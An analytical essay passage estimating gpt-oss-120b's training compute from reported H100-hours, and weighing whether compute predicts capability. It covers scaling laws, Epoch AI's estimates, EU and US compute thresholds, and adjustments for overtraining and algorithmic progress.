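All of these estimates assume that the 2.1 million hours cover only pretraining. That is probably right, but it is inferred from where the figure appears in the card. The heading above the figure suggests pretraining, and post-training has its own section right after it. However, the sentence before the figure names the hardware the models trained on without limiting it to one stage, so the hours could reasonably be read as the total for all training.

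If the hours include reinforcement learning, fewer went to pretraining, and the token estimate falls in proportion. If a fifth of the hours went to later stages, for example, the estimate would drop from 97 trillion tokens to 78 trillion.

The FLOP total would change too, because reinforcement learning needs a different count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts ten operations per active parameter for every token the model writes under GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. Writing a token takes one forward pass, which is two operations per active parameter. Scoring it with a fixed reference copy of the model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far, takes another two. Updating the model takes the usual six.

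Reinforcement learning can also take a much larger share of the hours than of the operations. OpenAI hasn't published the size of this stage, but as an illustration, suppose gpt-oss-120b generated a trillion tokens during it. At ten operations per active parameter per token, that is 5.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the 3.0 × 10²⁴ estimated above. But generating text one token at a time leaves chips idle for much of the time, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues report utilization well below 10 per cent throughout their post-training. At 5 per cent of the BF16 peak, the trillion tokens would take about 290,000 H100-hours, or 14 per cent of OpenAI's total.

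GPU-hour counts also differ in whether they include idle time. The Apertus team puts its main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, but calls this an underestimate because it leaves out loading the weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. With overheads, the team estimates that training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Both figures describe the same amount of training, so anyone applying the hardware formula to the larger one has to use a utilization averaged over the downtime as well. OpenAI doesn't say whether its GPU-hours for gpt-oss include these overheads.

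### The smaller model

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b needed "almost 10x fewer" hours than gpt-oss-120b, which implies a little over 210,000 H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilization, this comes to about 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP in BF16 or 6.0 × 10²³ in FP8. The model has 3.61 billion active parameters, so training takes 21.7 billion operations per token. That compute would therefore cover about 14 trillion tokens in BF16 or 28 trillion in FP8.

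That is about a seventh of the estimate for the larger model, because the hours fall by a factor of ten while the compute per token falls by a factor of 1.4. These token counts look normal for a small open model. *ÜberWeb*'s table lists 15 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 28 trillion for a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the LFM-2.5 family.

It would be odd, though, for OpenAI to train two sibling models on such different amounts of text, and the calculation gives that result only because it assumes equal utilization. If both models had instead processed the same number of tokens, the larger would have needed 1.4 times as many operations but taken ten times as many hours, so its utilization would have been one-seventh of the smaller model's. If the smaller run reached 50 per cent, the larger would have reached about 7 per cent, which is hard to believe of OpenAI.

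A difference in efficiency can explain some of the tenfold gap in hours but probably not all of it, and the larger model was most likely trained on more text. It has four times as many experts per layer, and OpenAI would have had to spread it over more chips, which usually lowers efficiency somewhat. If its utilization was half that of the smaller model, the gap in tokens shrinks from sevenfold to about 3.5-fold.

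### Epoch AI's estimate

A table accompanying Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models lists the training compute of gpt-oss-120b as 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table doesn't include a derivation. The figure is about 66 per cent of what the reported hours could yield at the BF16 peak, which is too high to be realistic, or about 33 per cent at the FP8 peak, which is near the bottom of the typical range. If Epoch AI derived the estimate from the published hours, it most likely assumed FP8. By the rule of six, the figure corresponds to about 159 trillion tokens.

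When a model has very little documentation, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that would match the undocumented model's scores. Epoch AI advises excluding these estimates from analyses that use compute to predict capability, since they already assume a relationship between the two. This method is unnecessary for gpt-oss-120b because its training hours are published.

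Epoch AI gives each entry in the database a confidence label, and each label stands for a 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Label | True value should lie within | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reports the value, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | A factor of about 31 | Training time or hardware is itself a guess |

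Epoch AI's confidence label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring any that the entry leaves blank. The label for gpt-oss-120b is "Confident", so its compute should lie between 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to between 53 trillion and 478 trillion tokens.

This label is perhaps a little generous. Epoch AI's example of a "Likely" entry is MedBERT, whose developers reported using one chip for one week but not the arithmetic precision, which could change the answer by a factor of four. OpenAI didn't report the precision either. For an H100, the choice between BF16 and FP8 changes the result by only a factor of two, and if utilization was between 30 and 50 per cent, every result in either format is within a factor of 2.2 of Epoch AI's number. At 15 per cent utilization in BF16, the true total would be 4.4 times lower than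 the entry, which is outside the interval. A total above the interval is less likely, because even reaching the top would require the chips to run at about 98 per cent of their FP8 peak for the whole run.

Despite the wide range, the compute from the reported hours almost certainly falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's central figure is about half the threshold. To reach the threshold in 2.1 million hours, OpenAI's chips would have had to average 67 per cent of their FP8 peak, well above what large runs normally achieve. If those hours cover pretraining alone, the compute used in later stages would also count towards the threshold. At 40 per cent utilization in FP8 throughout, reaching it would take another 1.4 million H100-hours.

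## The case that training compute indicates capability

Developers can forecast how much a model's prediction errors will fall when they train larger versions of it on more text. They rely on this pattern, and it supports judging a model's capability by its training compute. The link is looser across models from different developers, but analysts can still apply it to a model that nobody has tested yet.

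### Scaling laws

A pretrained model's error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token on average. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that error and training compute follow a power law, which is a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales:

log(error) = a + b × log(training compute)

Because b is negative, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were −0.05, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP would cut the error by about 11 per cent, and so would going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues refined the law by treating parameters and training tokens separately and adding a constant for the error that increasing either cannot remove. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the law to their results and forecast the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

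Capability is different from low prediction error, and people usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) partly addresses this difference by showing that benchmark accuracy itself rises predictably with training FLOP. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, researchers usually fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat while models are mostly guessing, climbs through the middle and flattens again near the top.

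The effect also appears in released models. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lists it beside its compute estimates. Here are three pairs of sibling models from 2023.

| Family | Training compute, smaller and larger model (FLOP) | ECI, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B and 70B) | 1.6 × 10²³ and 8.1 × 10²³ | 105.3 and 113.1 |
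| Yi (6B and 34B) | 1.3 × 10²³ and 6.1 × 10²³ | 104.1 and 117.4 |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | 1.0 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²³ | 106.5 and 112.4 |

The gains range from 11 to 20 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact slopes aren't very reliable, but the model with more compute scores higher in all three families.

### Comparing models from different developers

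Someone reading a model card usually wants to compare models across families, where the data, the design and the skill of the developer all vary. The best test of that so far comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and computed most of the training compute with the rule of six. Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, with scores corrected for guessing. They then fitted

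ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The left-hand side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer, which turns the sigmoid into a straight line. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. With both terms held fixed, ten times the compute would raise a model's accuracy from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent.

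The full equation accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in log-odds. Compute contributes 32 points of that, the developer 14 and shared progress about 7. The other 47 per cent is unexplained. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of the residual are 41 times more compute-efficient than those at the 10th. For models from the same company and period with equal compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 26 and 56 per cent.

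That is a lot of scatter, but some of it comes from how the sample was put together. Most of the models are on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Fine-tuned versions without their own token count were given the base model's. The sample therefore contains many groups of models with identical compute and different scores, and compute can't explain the differences within those groups. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45 per cent of the variation, and 36 per cent is unexplained. This result is probably a better guide for someone reading an official model card.

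Mertens and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This comes from breaking down the scores of just two models, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about one-sixtieth of that, which would make the increase in compute between the two models about 80-fold rather than 5,000-fold. At the study's own slope, an 80-fold increase would account for about 60 per cent of the rise in log-odds, whereas in the published analysis compute accounts for more than 100 per cent.

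Epoch AI's figure is itself a rough guess from benchmark scores, so it isn't conclusive. When Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier. That finding seems reliable, but "80 to 90 per cent" is more precise than the data allow.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best result developers can expect from a given amount of compute. Using about 7,000 models, it fits a sigmoid curve for each of six benchmarks. The curve takes the base model's pretraining compute and gives the score that 98 per cent of post-trained models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 54 per cent on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

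The ceiling curves were fitted to one period's models and checked against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the ceiling, so the ceiling there depends on the date as well as on compute.

The view that compute indicates capability fits these results better than it fits the scatter in the MIT study. Official pretrained models often score worse than rivals with less compute, but the ceiling for post-trained models rises fairly steadily with compute. On this reading, compute roughly determines how good a model can become, and post-training determines how close it gets to that limit. Knowing compute improves the predictions only moderately, though. A flat ceiling that ignores compute misses its target by 3.6 percentage points on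 later models, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a measure that penalises distance from the curve, the sigmoid does about a fifth better.

### Placing a model on the trend

A forecaster with a compute estimate can look up what other models of the same period achieved with a similar amount. These are Epoch AI's figures for gpt-oss-120b and four other open-weight models released within a few months of it.

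| Model | Release (2025) | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 | July | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | September | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 141.4 |

Someone with no access to gpt-oss-120b who knew only its compute and the other four rows would have correctly guessed an ECI in the low 140s. This is an easy test, because all five were among the stronger open models of their time, and a weak model with the same compute would have been less likely to make the list.

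The main practical advantage of compute over benchmarks is that it can be estimated before training starts. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining. Compute is also useful when people don't trust benchmark scores. Developers may tune their models to public benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data, but neither changes the number of operations in the training run.

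### How far open models trail closed ones

Forecasters also want to know how long it takes for a capability found only in closed models to appear in a model anyone can download. Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, differ by a similar amount.

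The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the gap is six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

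The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the leading open model, and a September estimate of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

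All of these may be underestimates. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on both kinds of test and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI adds that closed developers don't always release their best models.

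None of these estimates uses compute directly, but scaling laws can convert them into differences in compute. At the 11 to 20 points per tenfold increase seen in the 2023 families, an 8-point gap corresponds to about 2.5 to 5 times the compute. This range is only a rough guide, because extrapolating from small 2023 models to the best models of 2026 is unreliable. Still, it helps explain why people who hold this view pay so much attention to who can buy chips. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without access to ever more compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, however good its methods.

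### Inferring a developer's resources

A compute figure also indicates what its developer can afford. At 40 per cent utilization in BF16, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million H100-hours. At two dollars an hour, that costs $140 million, and finishing in 90 days would take more than 32,000 chips. At the same hourly price, a well-funded start-up could afford the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI has far greater resources than that, so readers can infer little from a small figure about the upper limit of a developer's resources.

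Epoch AI concluded that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic suggesting that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

While counting how many models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores.

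1. Collect benchmark scores for the undisclosed model and for models whose compute is known.
2. Drop known models that get less performance out of their compute than the Llama 3 family. The undisclosed models were probably more efficient than Llama 3, and older, less efficient models would make their compute look too high.
3. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid of score against compute.
4. Find the undisclosed model's score on each curve and read off the compute at that point.
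5. Take the median of those readings.

Suppose one benchmark's curve passes through 50 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70 per cent at 10²⁵. A score of 60 per cent would then correspond to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other benchmarks would give higher or lower figures, and taking the median limits the influence of any one outlier.

To check the method, Epoch AI withheld known training compute values and used the method to estimate them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

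| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

An error of a factor of 2.2 is small compared with the range of compute among language models, but large for a model near a legal threshold. The method places Qwen2.5 72B above 10²⁵ FLOP, though its training compute was below that. It also placed a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP above 10²⁵ when Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

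The curves also go out of date as methods improve. Epoch AI declined to use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, since the model's scores would have implied too much compute. It also doesn't use them for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computing while answering, so the method can't be used for gpt-oss-120b or most of today's leading models.

Including these estimates in a test of whether compute predicts capability would make the test circular. A model whose compute was estimated from the curve will fall on or near the curve however much compute its developer used, so adding enough such models would make any correlation look strong. Epoch AI's database records the estimation method for each entry so that researchers can filter these estimates out. Because of this circularity, Epoch's GPT-4.5 figure can't show that the MIT study's figure is wrong. If OpenAI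 used an unusually large amount of compute for the score GPT-4.5 got, an estimate from the curve would be too low.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

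The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties for general-purpose models, but they lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The 10²⁵ threshold therefore matters more to some open-weight developers than to closed ones. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

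California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set a threshold ten times higher, defining frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Threshold | What it decides | gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU guidelines) | Whether a model is likely to be general-purpose | 49 times the threshold |
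| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Whether the law presumes high-impact capabilities | About half |
| 10²⁶ operations (California and New York) | Whether a model counts as a frontier model | About a twentieth |

The result for the American threshold doesn't depend on guesses about number format or utilization, because even the full FP8 peak would give only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the European threshold that its result there may depend on which operations EU law counts.

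### Capable models below the threshold

The main objection to these laws is that a capable model can fall below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with less than a quarter of the compute used for the original GPT-4, but it scores 140.8 on the ECI, against 126.0 for GPT-4's March 2023 version. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. Developers' methods have improved, so the same compute now produces a more capable model, and some models depart from the trend for other reasons.

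Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" in connection with its 10²³ criterion, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

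EU law uses training compute roughly as a first filter. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and if the European Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The reply is stronger for models above the compute threshold than for those below it. A provider whose model the filter wrongly flags has good reason to present evidence of the mistake, but the provider of a capable model below the threshold has little reason to come forward, so someone else has to find that model by testing it. This is less of a problem for open-weight models because anyone can download and test them, though by then the weights are already public.

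Keeping the threshold current is harder, because there are reasons to move it both ways. If the aim is to catch any model with a given dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as developers learn to reach that capability with less compute. But the Act's standard is the capabilities of the most advanced models, and as those improve, 10²⁵ FLOP covers more and more models that don't meet it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were over the threshold, and another 22 that might be. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more could pass it within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Experts and EU governments had urged a change, but as of April the Commission hadn't committed to one.

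## The case for adjusting compute before comparing models

A threshold in FLOP goes out of date as methods improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with fewer operations. The capability gained per operation also depends on the model, which may be too small to make good use of its training compute or may have a design that learns more from each operation. Some analysts who accept that compute drives capability therefore convert each raw total into effective compute before comparing models. Effective compute is the amount that a stated reference method would have needed to reach the same result.

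Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the reference method would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match its performance. The model's effective compute is then 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a threefold gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with the size of the run, because some methods help large runs more than small ones.

### The loss formula

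The correction for overtraining has the most mathematics behind it. It uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that more parameters or tokens cannot remove. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too few tokens. More tokens shrink only the third term, so a small model eventually stops improving much however long the developer trains it.

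Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the constants, and its fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit is

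L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

By this fit, a compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for its own model, Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. The choice of parameter count matters much less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the fit with three ways of counting and got nearly the same constants each time.

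### gpt-oss-120b as a dense model

The simplest way to apply the formula to gpt-oss-120b is to treat it as a dense model with 5.13 billion parameters, trained on the 97 trillion tokens estimated earlier for BF16 at 40 per cent utilization. This works out to almost 19,000 tokens per parameter.

- The size term is 0.202 and the text term is 0.016, so the loss is about 2.035.
- The cheapest dense model with that loss has about 28 billion parameters and 0.54 trillion training tokens.
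- Training it takes 6 × 28 billion × 0.54 trillion, or about 9.2 × 10²² FLOP.
- gpt-oss-120b used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 33 times as much.

By this calculation, overtraining wasted 97 per cent of the compute if loss is the only measure. OpenAI may still have had good reason to overtrain, since a model with few active parameters needs little compute each time someone uses it.

Almost all of the remaining error is in the size term, so the result hardly depends on the number format or utilization.

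| Assumption | Tokens | Raw compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 15% | 36 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 14× |
| BF16 at 40% | 97 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²² | 33× |
| FP8 at 40% | 194 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 59× |
| Unlimited text | No limit | No limit | 1.4 × 10²³ | No limit |

Raw compute varies more than fivefold across the first three rows, but effective compute varies by only about 30 per cent. If the dense calculation were right, the details missing from OpenAI's card would matter very little to capability estimates.

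The penalty depends heavily on the choice of constants. At 97 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's original constants (before rounding) give a penalty of 10, and the corrected ones give 33. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, and its constants give about 95. All three fits describe much the same experiments. They disagree here because 97 trillion tokens is nearly 200 times the most text in any of those experiments, and the effect of small differences in the exponents grows when the formula is extrapolated that far. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this sort of problem as the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

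### What the stored parameters add

The dense calculation overstates the penalty because it counts only the active parameters. Different tokens use different experts, so the whole network can learn more than a dense model of 5.1 billion parameters. It presumably learns less than a dense model of 117 billion, which would apply every parameter to every token. The right N for the formula is between the two, and the penalty falls quickly as N rises.

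| Dense model with the same capacity | Effective compute (FLOP) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion parameters | 9.2 × 10²² | 33× |
| 10 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 9× |
| 15 billion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 5× |
| 37 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | None |

Studies of mixtures of experts give some idea of which row to use. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain over a dense model at about twofold for the same compute, but they took this figure from earlier literature and did not test it. The gain probably depends on how sparse the model is, meaning how small a share of its experts each token uses. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on Moonshot's earlier model, reports that the company found a "sparsity scaling law" in which adding experts consistently lowered the loss when the operations were held fixed. Moonshot therefore used 384 experts in K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept the number active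 at eight. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses one expert in 32, K2 one in 48 and Kimi K3 one in 56.

*SMELT* (2026) builds sparsity into the loss formula. It replaces N with the operations per token and scales the size term according to sparsity, but doesn't change the text term. It expresses a gain as the fraction of compute saved at equal loss, so a saving of 50 per cent is a twofold gain.

If sparsity acts through the size term, a twofold gain has the same effect in the formula as doubling N. For gpt-oss-120b, this corresponds to the 10-billion row, where the penalty is about nine. Effective compute rises by a factor of 3.5, more than the twofold gain, because the size term makes up 93 per cent of the model's reducible error, compared with only about half in a compute-optimal model.

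This extends the twofold figure to a model trained on far more text per parameter than usual, and gains don't always hold under such training. *Complex KDA* (2026) compares the standard transformer with newer designs that carry a running memory through the text. It observed that the newer designs' advantage declined in small, heavily overtrained models. The decline didn't show clearly in the fitted exponents, so a researcher relying on a scaling law alone might have missed it. If mixtures of experts behave the same way, the penalty for gpt-oss-120b is larger than nine.

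Nesov, whose token estimate the earlier calculation used, reached a similar figure by another method. He started from the 40 tokens per parameter that he took as compute-optimal for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, then multiplied by five or six because he thought a model as sparse as gpt-oss-120b should be trained on more text per active parameter. This gave 200 to 240 tokens per active parameter, by which standard the model is 80 to 180 times overtrained, depending on the number format. From Meta's curves of loss against model size at fixed compute, he judged that this overtraining reduces effective compute by a factor of five to ten. His raw total of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP then falls to between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁴, enough to train a compute-optimal dense model of about 65 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. If OpenAI trained in BF16, the same reduction leaves roughly half as much effective compute.

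Under the same assumptions, Nesov estimated that DeepSeek-V3 was overtrained by only about a factor of two, and so made little or no adjustment to its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The corrected formula also supports a small adjustment. If V3 were a dense model with 37 billion parameters, its penalty would be 2.3, before any allowance for the experts it stores.

A penalty of five to ten for gpt-oss-120b seems more believable than 33, because any reasonable allowance for the other 112 billion parameters lowers the penalty considerably. However, both methods of reaching the lower figure depend on a guess about sparsity, and a published loss curve from OpenAI would be better evidence than either.

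### Better methods and the release date

The largest correction for most comparisons is for the date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind Epoch AI's ECI. They then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. Measuring k required models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

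The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from k. The estimated yearly gain is fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. The plausible range across all three is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress in methods. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

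Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and added up the efficiency gains. Switching from the LSTM, an older kind of language network, to the transformer made by far the largest difference, and the gain grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year from 2012, compared with 2.83-fold in an earlier study. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. For small training runs they found less than a hundredfold gain over the entire period, so a single yearly rate will probably overstate the gains for small models.

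| Estimate | Yearly gain | Delay worth as much as doubling the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9× (3 to 40) | About 4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× (1 to 50) | About 5 months |
| Earlier study cited by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.83× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | About 11 months |

The last column shows why the release date matters as much as the hours. If the yearly gain is sixfold, 2.1 million H100-hours in August 2025 were equivalent to 12.6 million a year earlier. If it is 2.1-fold, they were equivalent to 4.4 million. Without this correction, someone comparing two model cards from different years can easily misjudge which model is stronger.

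gpt-oss-120b scores 14.8 ECI points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with less than a quarter of the compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 to 20 points, matching that score by scale alone would take 5 to 22 times GPT-4's compute. Methods must therefore have improved at least 22-fold, and perhaps 90-fold, in 29 months, or roughly four- to sixfold a year. This isn't independent support for Ho and colleagues, since the index comes from their framework. The improvement also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A jump like that makes a smooth yearly rate misleading for models released just before or after it.

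Some evidence suggests that the date matters less than compute. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, shared progress over time explained far less of the variation in scores than compute did. However, the sample left out reasoning models and mixed very small models with very large ones, so compute could explain far more of the variation than it could among leading models of similar size.

Using a yearly rate also assumes that developers improve at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a reason to think they roughly do: researchers change employers, companies read one another's papers, and methods spread between small and large developers in both directions. According to the essay, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute is unlikely to make up the difference through better methods.

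### Better data

Developers have also improved their training text, but the gain is hard to isolate. The data company DatologyAI reports in *ÜberWeb* that its models match strong public ones on multilingual tests with 4 to 10 times less training compute. In one comparison, its 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat a 1.2-billion-parameter model that was trained on 28 trillion tokens and used ten times the compute.

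The smaller model is heavily overtrained, so the apparent tenfold gain can't be attributed to data alone. Even without accounting for data quality, the corrected loss formula predicts a lower loss for the larger model, 2.15 against 2.18. Better data may have widened the margin, but the comparison can't show by how much. DatologyAI's controlled runs are more informative because they fixed model size at 3 billion parameters and training at 60 billion tokens. In those runs, curating the text separately for each language raised scores by about 17 per cent on average.

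Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of general web text datasets in which most older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. One newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

### Moonshot's figure for Kimi K3

Moonshot made this kind of adjustment for its own models when it claimed that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. The two models came out a year apart, so the claim implies that efficiency grew about 2.5 times in a year. That is slightly above Gundlach and colleagues' rate and well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate, though within Ho and colleagues' range.

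In K3's model card, Moonshot attributes the gain to the new architecture, including the larger number of experts. In the abstract of the technical report, it also credits "refined training and data recipes". Neither passage gives the loss, benchmark or compute budget at which Moonshot compared the models, so readers can't tell whether the factor holds at K3's full size or only in smaller test runs.

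According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one component, a new way of passing information between layers called Attention Residuals, matched a standard model with 20 per cent less training compute. That is a 1.25-fold gain, so if gains multiplied, everything else would have to supply another twofold gain. But gains may not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested one by one, the total gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains.

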